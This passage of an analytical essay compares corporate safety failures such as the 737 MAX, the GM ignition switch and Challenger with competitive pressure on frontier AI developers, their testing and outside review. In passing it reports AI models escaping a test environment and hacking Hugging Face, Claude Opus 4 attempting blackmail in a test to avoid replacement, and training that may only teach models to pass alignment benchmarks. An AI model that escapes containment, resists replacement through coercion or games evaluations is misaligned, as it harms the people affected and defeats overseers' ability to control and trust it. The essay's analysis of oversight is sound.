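GPT-4o's week of tests doesn't seem to have been an isolated case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had once allowed months for safety testing, now gave testers just days. Chivers (2025) summarised the report for Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* and connected it to fears of an arms race.

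A shorter test can still be good, because software can run thousands of test conversations overnight and a developer that often releases small improvements may not need to repeat every test each time. But automation helps less with some problems, which show up only after a skilled person has spent weeks trying to make a model misbehave. The cut in testing time from months to days is a warning sign, but it isn't enough to work out how much less OpenAI's testers found.

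Developers' safety rules also take rivals into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements in response to rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply matching whatever a competitor does. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them, and it would be deciding while a competitor was taking its customers.

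Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules under which it develops and releases models. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

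The argument is serious, and it matches the models in which dropping out of a race doesn't remove the danger. But the other developers can use it too, and if every company holds back only when its rivals do, a single reckless one can loosen the rules for all of them. Both policies concern safeguards and pauses more than launch dates, so they aren't direct evidence about launch timing, but they show that two leading developers have decided in advance that a competitor's conduct may change how cautious they are.

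Companies also have to apply strict rules once they adopt them. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development. OpenAI itself decided whether that rule applied, even though it would lose ground by pausing. It did pause one kind of training for two weeks in August.

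### Releases that developers held back

The best evidence against the idea that AI companies time releases to compete with rivals also comes from OpenAI. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

Safety tests stopped this release while OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic, which wouldn't have happened if OpenAI always put its rivals' release schedule first. Collections of disasters leave out events like this because no accident occurred. But a replacement arrived within weeks, and no outside authority could have required the delay. The decision shows that OpenAI can hold a model back, but we don't know whether it would accept a delay of a year.

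Anthropic has restricted who can use a model instead of withholding it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model, both released in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. This limits the most dangerous uses at a fairly low commercial cost, because Anthropic can still sell the model to everyone else.

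Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's test scores. This was a real sacrifice for a company that competes partly on benchmarks. But Moonshot then published the weights in November, after which it could no longer withdraw the model if the precaution proved too weak.

In September 2026 leading AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. Mills reported that their chief executives were proposing more independent oversight and outside evaluators. At the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. They needed better models to justify their valuations, and they had to stop customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models. President Trump wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and said he wouldn't slow the industry down.

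The calls may be sincere. A company may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that leading companies could force a slowdown by not using their vast computing power to improve models. That would be better evidence of restraint than a speech, because rivals could see what the companies were giving up.

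### Whether launch timing carries over

At least part of the cause of the Note 7 failure is also present in frontier AI. OpenAI set GPT-4o's release date before testing the model, and its staff described the rush. The claim that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's event is still an allegation, though the one-day gap between the two makes it plausible. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that the practice isn't universal, even within one company.

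The two cases differ more in how the failures are corrected. Samsung's phones failed unmistakably, and the company paid billions of dollars within months. OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model far faster than Samsung could collect its phones, but only after someone recognises the problem. In 2025 it reversed a flawed update to GPT-4o within days. The Raines' lawyers, however, allege that ChatGPT's part in Adam's death came to light only because his parents searched his devices afterwards. GPT-4o had been in use for 15 months when they sued, whereas Samsung launched and withdrew the Note 7 within 52 days.

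The risk of rushing a launch to beat a rival therefore carries over to AI when the harms are hard to notice or the model is open-weight. It carries over less to obvious faults in hosted models, because the developer can quickly withdraw the model, much as Samsung recalled the Note 7. Withdrawal is still too late for harm that is irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

Samsung's experience also suggests that delaying a release helps little unless testers use the extra time to look for different faults. Samsung added X-rays and disassembly to its checks within five months of the Note 7's launch. OpenAI published results from multi-turn conversations 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, and in February 2026 it was still announcing new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

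## The Boeing 737 MAX and design commitments that are hard to undo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with new engines that would burn up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing's competing aircraft was the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967. Boeing's chief executive said in February 2011 that the company would design a new aircraft to replace it. That July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, agreed to buy 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Of the Boeing jets, 100 would be 737s with new engines, a version Boeing hadn't yet decided to build. Boeing's board approved that version, the 737 MAX, the following month.

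Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The first of its five themes is the financial pressure on Boeing to compete with the A320neo. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics to save money. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of its findings come from Boeing's emails and minutes.

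The role of competition is clearer here than in the Galaxy Note 7 case, because Boeing changed its plan within weeks of losing a large order to Airbus. But the new plan, to put new engines on an old airframe, wasn't unsafe in itself. Airbus had done the same while competing with Boeing.

### How new engines led to new software

The 737 sits close to the ground, so the larger engines didn't fit where the old ones had been. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. When the nose points steeply upward, engines in that position produce extra lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tends to push the nose up even more. Boeing added software to counter this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

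Boeing had also committed to a 737 MAX that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, without simulator training. Avoiding that training saves airlines a lot of money. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed it.

From then on, any change that might require simulator training could cost Boeing money. In 2013 an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading, which pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might require simulator training. That June, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They noted in their minutes that if they called it a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

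The first version of MCAS was for rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, close to a stall. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, because less air flows over it. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. According to the New York Times, the low-speed version could also activate without the second signal that the first version had required, unusually strong g-forces.

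That left MCAS dependent on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. It did so more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond in time. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot responds to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and was not required to. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing also did not update the hazard analysis it had given the agency, which still listed the limit as 0.6 degrees.

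The old airframe made software like MCAS attractive, but it didn't force Boeing to rely on one sensor. The aircraft already carried a second, and the corrected MCAS compares the two. Boeing's promise that pilots wouldn't need simulator training better explains why it played the system down. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required simulator training after all.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

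The FAA had to certify the MAX before airlines could fly it, so this failure got through an approval process. Much of the checking was done through delegated certification, in which Boeing's own employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met its rules. Delegation has practical advantages, because the FAA has far fewer engineers than the industry and the maker's staff know the aircraft best. It was also in use through decades in which flying became much safer.

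On the MAX, some representatives spotted the danger. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could handle repeated activations. Faulty data and repeated activations contributed to both crashes. Boeing didn't properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative didn't pass them to the FAA. Another representative had agreed in 2013 to the plan to present MCAS as an addition to an old system.

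A 2016 Boeing survey suggests why representatives might have kept quiet. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA also failed to connect what its staff knew. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The Transportation Department's Inspector General found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff had known of the redesign but key certification engineers had not.

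Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in existing models, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737. Boeing obtained an exception to a rule on crew alerts by arguing that a modern alerting system would be impractical and expensive on such an old design. The House committee also blamed regulatory capture, citing cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts. The Inspector General concluded in a final report that much work remained to fix the certification process (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

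### When it pays to carry on

The billions a firm has spent on a design are gone whatever it does next, so they shouldn't affect whether it starts again. But people often let past spending influence their decisions. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes an experiment in which some theatregoers were randomly given discounts on season tickets. Those who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season.

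A firm can also have good commercial reasons to carry on. Suppose it has spent $5 billion on an aircraft when its engineers find a serious flaw. Finishing the aircraft as it is will cost another $2 billion, and the flaw has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs the firm $20 billion. The expected cost of finishing is therefore $6 billion (2 + 0.2 × 20). A fresh design would cost $5 billion and avoid the flaw, but would arrive three years later.

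If the firm has no rival, its customers have to wait, so the delay costs it little. The firm starts again, because that costs $5 billion and finishing the flawed aircraft costs $6 billion. If a rival would take $3 billion of the firm's profits during the three-year delay, starting again costs $8 billion, so the firm finishes the flawed aircraft.

With these numbers, a firm without a rival starts again if the chance of disaster is above 15 percent, and a firm with a rival does so only if it is above 30 percent. The rival therefore changes the decision only when the chance is between those two figures. If the disaster would also cost passengers and their families $30 billion that the firm never pays, the total expected cost of finishing is $12 billion. Starting again would then be better for society even with the rival, but the firm would still choose to finish.

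Boeing had a third option: repair MCAS and give up the promise about training. If, in the example, this adds $1 billion in discounts and lost orders and cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent, the expected cost is $3.2 billion. That is less than the cost of either finishing or restarting, with or without a rival. A firm would reject this option only if it thought the danger was already small. If managers put the chance of disaster at 2 percent, for example, leaving the flaw alone would seem to cost only $2.4 billion.

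Something like this probably happened at Boeing. Its hazard analysis described a weaker MCAS than the one on the aircraft, so fixing it would have looked like a poor use of money. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training because it was competing with Airbus, but it also misjudged the possible consequences of avoiding it.

### An industry that settled on one reactor

A design can also become hard to undo for a whole industry. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both removes heat and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of this design to the US Navy, which chose light water for its submarines and paid for much of the early development. Light water therefore had a long head start when utilities began to buy reactors. Each plant made the next one easier to build,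 and light water was entrenched by the time other designs were ready.

Cowan noted that many considered light water inferior to other designs, such as gas-cooled reactors. That is hard to prove, because nobody gave the alternatives as much money and practice. The light water case is also not a competition-driven safety failure as defined here, since the Navy had no commercial rival. But it shows a limit of the restart calculation, because Boeing could have designed a new aircraft using methods it knew well, whereas a company that abandoned light water had to use a technology that the whole industry had less experience with.

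### What plays the airframe's part in AI

In AI, the closest equivalent to the 737's airframe is the training method. Developers replace their models often, but they reuse much of the method, including the data, reward systems and tests. They also reuse evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to believe that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that the developer didn't intend.

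This resembles certifying a derivative aircraft. The approach is reasonable as long as the new AI model behaves like the earlier ones. Anthropic also relies on tests of the new models and on experiments with deliberately bad training. But one limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Something similar happened with MCAS, which became a different hazard when Boeing made it stronger.

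A flaw in the method could therefore pass from one model to the next. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. If it has only taught them to do well on benchmarks, replacing the model won't help. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards models for good results, after a series of incidents in 2026. Slowing a training method is easier than replacing it, however.

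Data centres are a looser commitment because they don't tie a developer to any one design. The chips can train a safer model as easily as a dangerous one. But the developer has to pay for them, which makes a long pause expensive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of Anthropic's actions, which includes deals for $500 billion in computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He also argued that a company does much more to raise safety standards across the industry if it is at the frontier. A developer that believes this has another reason not to fall behind.

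Customers can also become committed to an agent. A bank that has given an agent access to its payment systems and adjusted its procedures to how the agent behaves has to test everything again before switching to another model, so it may prefer to keep a model with a known weakness. The strength of this effect depends on the work, since a programmer who uses a model to draft code can switch to another developer's model in an afternoon.

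Users can become attached to a model too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. That same month, OpenAI published GPT-4o's weak results on self-harm requests in longer conversations. The reversal shows that the technical ability to switch a model off isn't always enough to retire it. However, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o to move people to its successor, not because of a safety finding, and it might not have given way on a safety recall. In January 2026 OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it removed the model from ChatGPT the following month.

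The comparison with an aircraft largely fails for faults in a single AI model. Airlines fly a jet for decades, whereas a developer replaces its models within months and can withdraw a hosted one in a day. Retraining usually takes weeks or months, so a developer that starts again loses far less time than Boeing would have. It may still lose a lot of business meanwhile, because its customers can switch quickly and rivals keep releasing better models.

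The reply is weaker when the fault is in the training method. Boeing also replaced the 737 repeatedly, and each new version kept much of the old one. Frequent replacement gives a developer more chances to correct a bad method, but only if it recognises the problem and has a better one. If its competitors all use similar methods, as reactor builders did, it may have no tested alternative.

### Developers as their own inspectors

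An AI developer's own testers resemble Boeing's authorised representatives, except that the representatives acted for a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, while the testers answer only to the company. Aviation engineers also have detailed rules to check a design against. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

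Outside reviewers fill part of this gap. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

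The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They were in roughly the position of an FAA engineer who reads Boeing's hazard analysis but can't examine the aircraft. Some material that wasn't in the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

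METR had much more access for its next assessment, in November, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This may be a good reason, since publishing such details could make the race faster, but it also means that competition limits what outsiders can check. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to publish its main conclusions. One of these, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

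Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR also discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

The objection about authority is hard to answer, but the one about independence is weaker because METR has repeatedly published criticism that a reviewer beholden to the company would probably have left out. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the text. At Boeing, by contrast, the representatives' doubts about MCAS stayed inside the company until after the crashes.

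Outside review of AI models can also come too late. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it was reassured partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Aviation regulators had similar reassurance about the MAX, which carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash. After that crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China, the European Union and Canada then grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed three days after the crash. METR can publish a warning about a model, but it doesn't have a regulator's power to make Anthropic withdraw it.

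## The General Motors ignition switch and warnings that did not stop a product

General Motors (GM) had evidence that its ignition switch was too loose before it sold any cars with it. In 2001 its engineers specified that turning the key out of the "Run" position should require at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque. Early versions of the switch required less. The supplier warned that fixing this would strain other components, cost more and cause delay. Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge, replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on.

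GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and then into the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key to "Accessory". This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM admitted all this in a 2015 settlement with prosecutors, which is part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

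### From a loose key to a recall

Customers, test drivers and journalists reported stalls almost at once. In June 2005 two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found they could switch it off with a knee. GM acknowledged the problem publicly but told a newspaper it wasn't a safety issue. Its engineers treated the stalls as a "customer satisfaction" problem, wrongly believing that drivers could still control a car without power steering, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

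GM staff understood that cost shouldn't matter once they had identified a safety problem, but they had labeled the stalls an inconvenience, so a fix had to pay for itself. In March 2005 engineers closed their first inquiry because no remedy offered "an acceptable business case". GM also turned down a new key with a small hole in place of a long slot, which would have greatly reduced the stalls for less than a dollar a car. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who investigated the delay for GM's board, found that neither of the two "best solutions" presented to a committee that March involved improving the switch (*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, 2014). One manager on the Cobalt argued that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that GM should fix it whatever the cost, but his colleagues disagreed.

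GM sent its dealers a notice in February 2005 that warned of stalls. A fuller bulletin later that year left out the word "stall", so dealers who searched for that word wouldn't find the bulletin. A senior manager had removed it to avoid attracting the attention of the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The bulletin offered customers who complained an insert that turned the slot in their key into a hole, and about 430 people received one.

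In April 2006 DeGiorgio authorised a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number. For years GM's investigators couldn't understand why airbags failed mainly in the older cars, because the switches appeared identical. Fortune (2014) reported that DeGiorgio denied wrongdoing and said under oath that he didn't remember authorising the change.

People outside GM linked the ignition switch to the airbag failures about five years before GM's engineers did. In February 2007, after examining a Cobalt in which two teenagers had died, a Wisconsin police officer wrote that the ignition seemed to have been in "Accessory", which stopped the airbags from inflating. GM's engineers traced the fault only in the spring of 2012, when they noticed in a scrapyard that a Cobalt's key turned too easily and sent a colleague to a bait shop for a fish-weighing scale to measure the force.

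Federal rules gave GM five working days to report a known safety defect. GM took about 20 months, partly because staff wanted to perfect the remedy and explain why newer cars were unaffected. It announced a recall on 7 February 2014, and by March the recall covered more than 2 million cars.

GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept an airbag from inflating. The GM-funded compensation program accepted 124 of 473 death claims, according to the final report that Autoblog (2015) reproduced. The program did no engineering tests of whether the switch had caused each crash and ignored any negligence by the driver. In 92 of the 124 cases, the file contained clear evidence of speeding, drink-driving, an unfastened seat belt or something similar. An airbag might still have saved some of these people, so the true number of deaths caused by the switch could lie anywhere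 between 15 and 124, or outside that range. The program's figures are better evidence of the harm from delay, since 271 of the 399 death and injury claims it accepted came from crashes on or after 10 July 2009, more than four years after GM closed its first inquiry.

### Competition or plain cost control

GM was short of money. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes Valukas describing the 2000s as a time of "extraordinary cost-cutting" at the company. GM cut engineering staff and routinely bought parts from the lowest bidder. A Compliance Week column reports that it also reduced a team that studied safety data from eight engineers to three while its sales and market share were falling.

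Rival carmakers therefore contributed to the pressure, but so did high labour costs and the financial crisis. A carmaker without competitors might also have refused to pay for a fix it saw as a matter of convenience. Competition can even favour caution. In 2004 a GM vice president told staff to stop defects because "the marketplace has zero tolerance" for them. According to a photo caption in Canadian Underwriter's *General Motors ignition switch deaths total 124 as compensation fund nears completion* (2015), GM made its switches smoother after drivers complained that the old ones felt cheap. This is a more direct link to competition. It might explain why GM wanted a looser switch, but not why it accepted one below its own minimum.

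There is no good evidence that GM would have fixed the switch if it had had no rivals. Supplying the new key for all the cars GM later recalled would have cost around $2 million, whereas the company offered victims $594.5 million and forfeited $900 million to the government. Even a carmaker under intense competition would have paid for the key if its managers had understood the danger. The case therefore doesn't meet the definition of a competition-driven safety failure, but it shows in unusual detail how a large firm can fail to act on a warning.

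### What the Ford Pinto memo was

*The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) tells one version of a simpler, well-known story about cars and cost, in which Ford expected fires in its Pinto to kill 180 people and seriously burn another 180. In this version, Ford valued each life at $200,000 and concluded that lawsuits would cost $49.5 million, less than the $137 million needed to improve the cars at $11 each.

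Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had written the memo for NHTSA, which was considering a rule about fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas the notorious Pinto fires followed rear-end collisions. The memo covered cars and light trucks across the whole American industry and compared the cost of the rule with its benefit to society, not with Ford's legal bills. The figure of $200,000 per death came from NHTSA.

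Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford entirely. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over a Pinto fire, citing evidence that managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had put off inexpensive improvements. The year before, an Indiana jury had acquitted the company of criminal charges. In an article about that trial, the law professor Richard Epstein mentions the accusation that Ford had hurried to sell a car weighing under 2,000 pounds for under $2,000.

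GM produced a document closer to the legend. In 1973 a junior engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated that fuel-fed fires killed 500 people a year in GM cars. Using a figure of $200,000 per death, he estimated that these deaths cost GM $2.40 per car. Ivey added that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life". GM maintained in court that the analysis was his own and not company policy.

The engineers who turned down the new key made nearly the opposite of the mistake in the Pinto legend. They counted the cost of the fix but left out deaths. Even at $200,000 per life, a $2 million key would have been worth its cost if it prevented ten deaths. A cold-blooded calculation that included the effect on the airbags would probably have led GM to change the key.

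### Three ways to lose a warning

A firm can conceal a warning, lose it between departments, or get so used to a fault that the warning no longer seems alarming (normalization of deviance). Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

GM concealed some things, but investigators disagreed about how much. In 2014 Valukas told the U.S. House that he had found nobody who recognised information about the Cobalt as a safety matter and deliberately withheld it. In the 2015 settlement, however, GM admitted that some of its staff knew of the defect by spring 2012, kept it out of the normal recall process and misled NHTSA about how promptly that process worked.

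Valukas interviewed more than 230 witnesses, but GM's board had hired him, and he was also one of the lawyers who represented GM in the settlement. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a "corporate defense against criminal charges" and argued that it left out evidence that top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. The settlement is the better guide to the last two years, but it largely supports Valukas on 2004 and 2005, since it also found that the engineers who rejected the fixes hadn't realised the switch could disable the airbags.

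Some GM employees, though, understood by 2001 that turning off the power would disable the airbags. Later, GM's lawyers had files on the crashes, its engineers had complaints about stalls, and DeGiorgio had made a change that would have explained the pattern. Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told the Senate that staff didn't even use the information in GM's own databases. Fear made things worse. Steven Oakley, an employee, told Valukas he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

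The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found that gas had eroded some of the seals, which the design didn't allow for. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept some erosion.

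On 27 January 1986, Thiokol engineers argued against launching Challenger the next morning because they feared that the seals would fail in the cold. By then they had to prove that a launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. According to Vaughan, the people who approved the launch sincerely thought it was safe, and nobody knowingly put the schedule ahead of lives.

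Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The 24 safe flights before it were weak evidence that the risk was low. If every flight had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely (0.96 to the power of 24). With a 10 percent risk, the chance would have been about one in twelve. The earlier flights had also all launched in warmer conditions than Challenger did that morning.

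People at GM also got used to the fault. When the company finally changed the Cobalt's key in 2009, an engineer wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea". But GM's cars were killing people in crashes during those years, so the main problem was that those who knew about the stalls hadn't connected them with the deaths.

### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers show the same drift as NASA. They identify four causes in earlier disasters: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, organisational structures that keep information from decision-makers, and declining independent oversight. They find all four in AI, where developers compete hard, treat uneventful releases as evidence of safety, separate safety teams from product teams,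 and write and enforce most of their own safety rules. A company could therefore complete all its own safety checks and still become steadily less safe.

Parts of this are well supported, such as developers' control over their own release decisions and Anthropic's reliance on experience with earlier models. The evidence that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof, as they did at NASA, is much weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for this claim, but three date from 2014 to 2018, before today's commercial race began, and one of those three is a theoretical model. They also suggest that developers may record the results of adversarial tests without acting on them, but the two 2022 papers they cite are about how to run such tests. None of these sources shows what managers did with a particular warning.

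Their use of the 737 MAX also stretches the concept, because Boeing did not see its flight-control software misfire repeatedly and come to accept it. The concerns that never reached the regulator look more like warnings lost between departments.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that the same resignations and policy changes could come from organisations that are learning. They also concede that AI companies are much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was. To tell drift from learning, they propose examining every revision of the companies' safety policies. A learning company's revisions should follow new safety information, while a drifting company's rules should loosen after competitive events and make more allowance for rivals.

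OpenAI's allowance for rivals with weaker safeguards and Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause both fit the second pattern. But both revisions were public before Barkett and colleagues proposed the test, so they can't count as successful predictions. A fair test would have to include revisions that made the rules stricter, and someone would have to classify all the revisions without knowing what competitors had just done.

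OpenAI's response to its models' attack on Hugging Face is evidence against drift, or at least against severe drift. The company published an account of the incident and paused some of its training, whereas NASA kept flying with damaged seals. It would be more worrying if an AI company kept finding the same fault in successive models and gradually stopped treating it as a reason to delay.

### What AI employees have warned about

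In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused anyway. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause embarrassed him. The company then released former employees from the promise. GM's engineers mostly feared for their jobs, whereas these terms could have kept people quiet after they had left.

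The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to give up such agreements, set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct and many AI risks weren't yet regulated.

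Others have explained their concerns when they left. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. William Saunders testified to the Senate that September. By February 2026, Tech Brew was reporting safety-related departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

These accounts come from people who were worried enough to leave, so they don't represent everyone who stayed. Most criticise the company's priorities rather than identify a specific fault that it ignored. If the New York Times is right that safety warnings were dismissed at OpenAI, that would be a closer parallel with GM.

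California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, meets some of the letter's demands. It protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage critical safety risks. Their employers may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report, and brief directors every quarter.

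The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. GM's switch killed people one or two at a time, so an equivalent fault in an AI model wouldn't qualify, although other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct. The act also wouldn't have helped the GM engineers who thought a stall was merely annoying, because it mainly protects people who already recognise a danger and want to report it. It therefore addresses concealment better than lost warnings or normalization.

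AI developers also publish unflattering findings about their own products, which GM didn't do until its recall. GM told the public that a knee could switch off a Cobalt but said this wasn't dangerous. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report that the model often tried to blackmail an engineer in one test scenario to avoid being replaced. Outsiders could repeat and criticise the experiment. A company that routinely publishes such results is less likely to hide a known fault or lose track of it.

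Publication doesn't rule out normalization, though, because NASA's engineers had also documented the damaged seals openly. If a company reports the same bad behaviour in model after model and nothing terrible follows, readers may come to see it as normal for AI. Developers also choose what to publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

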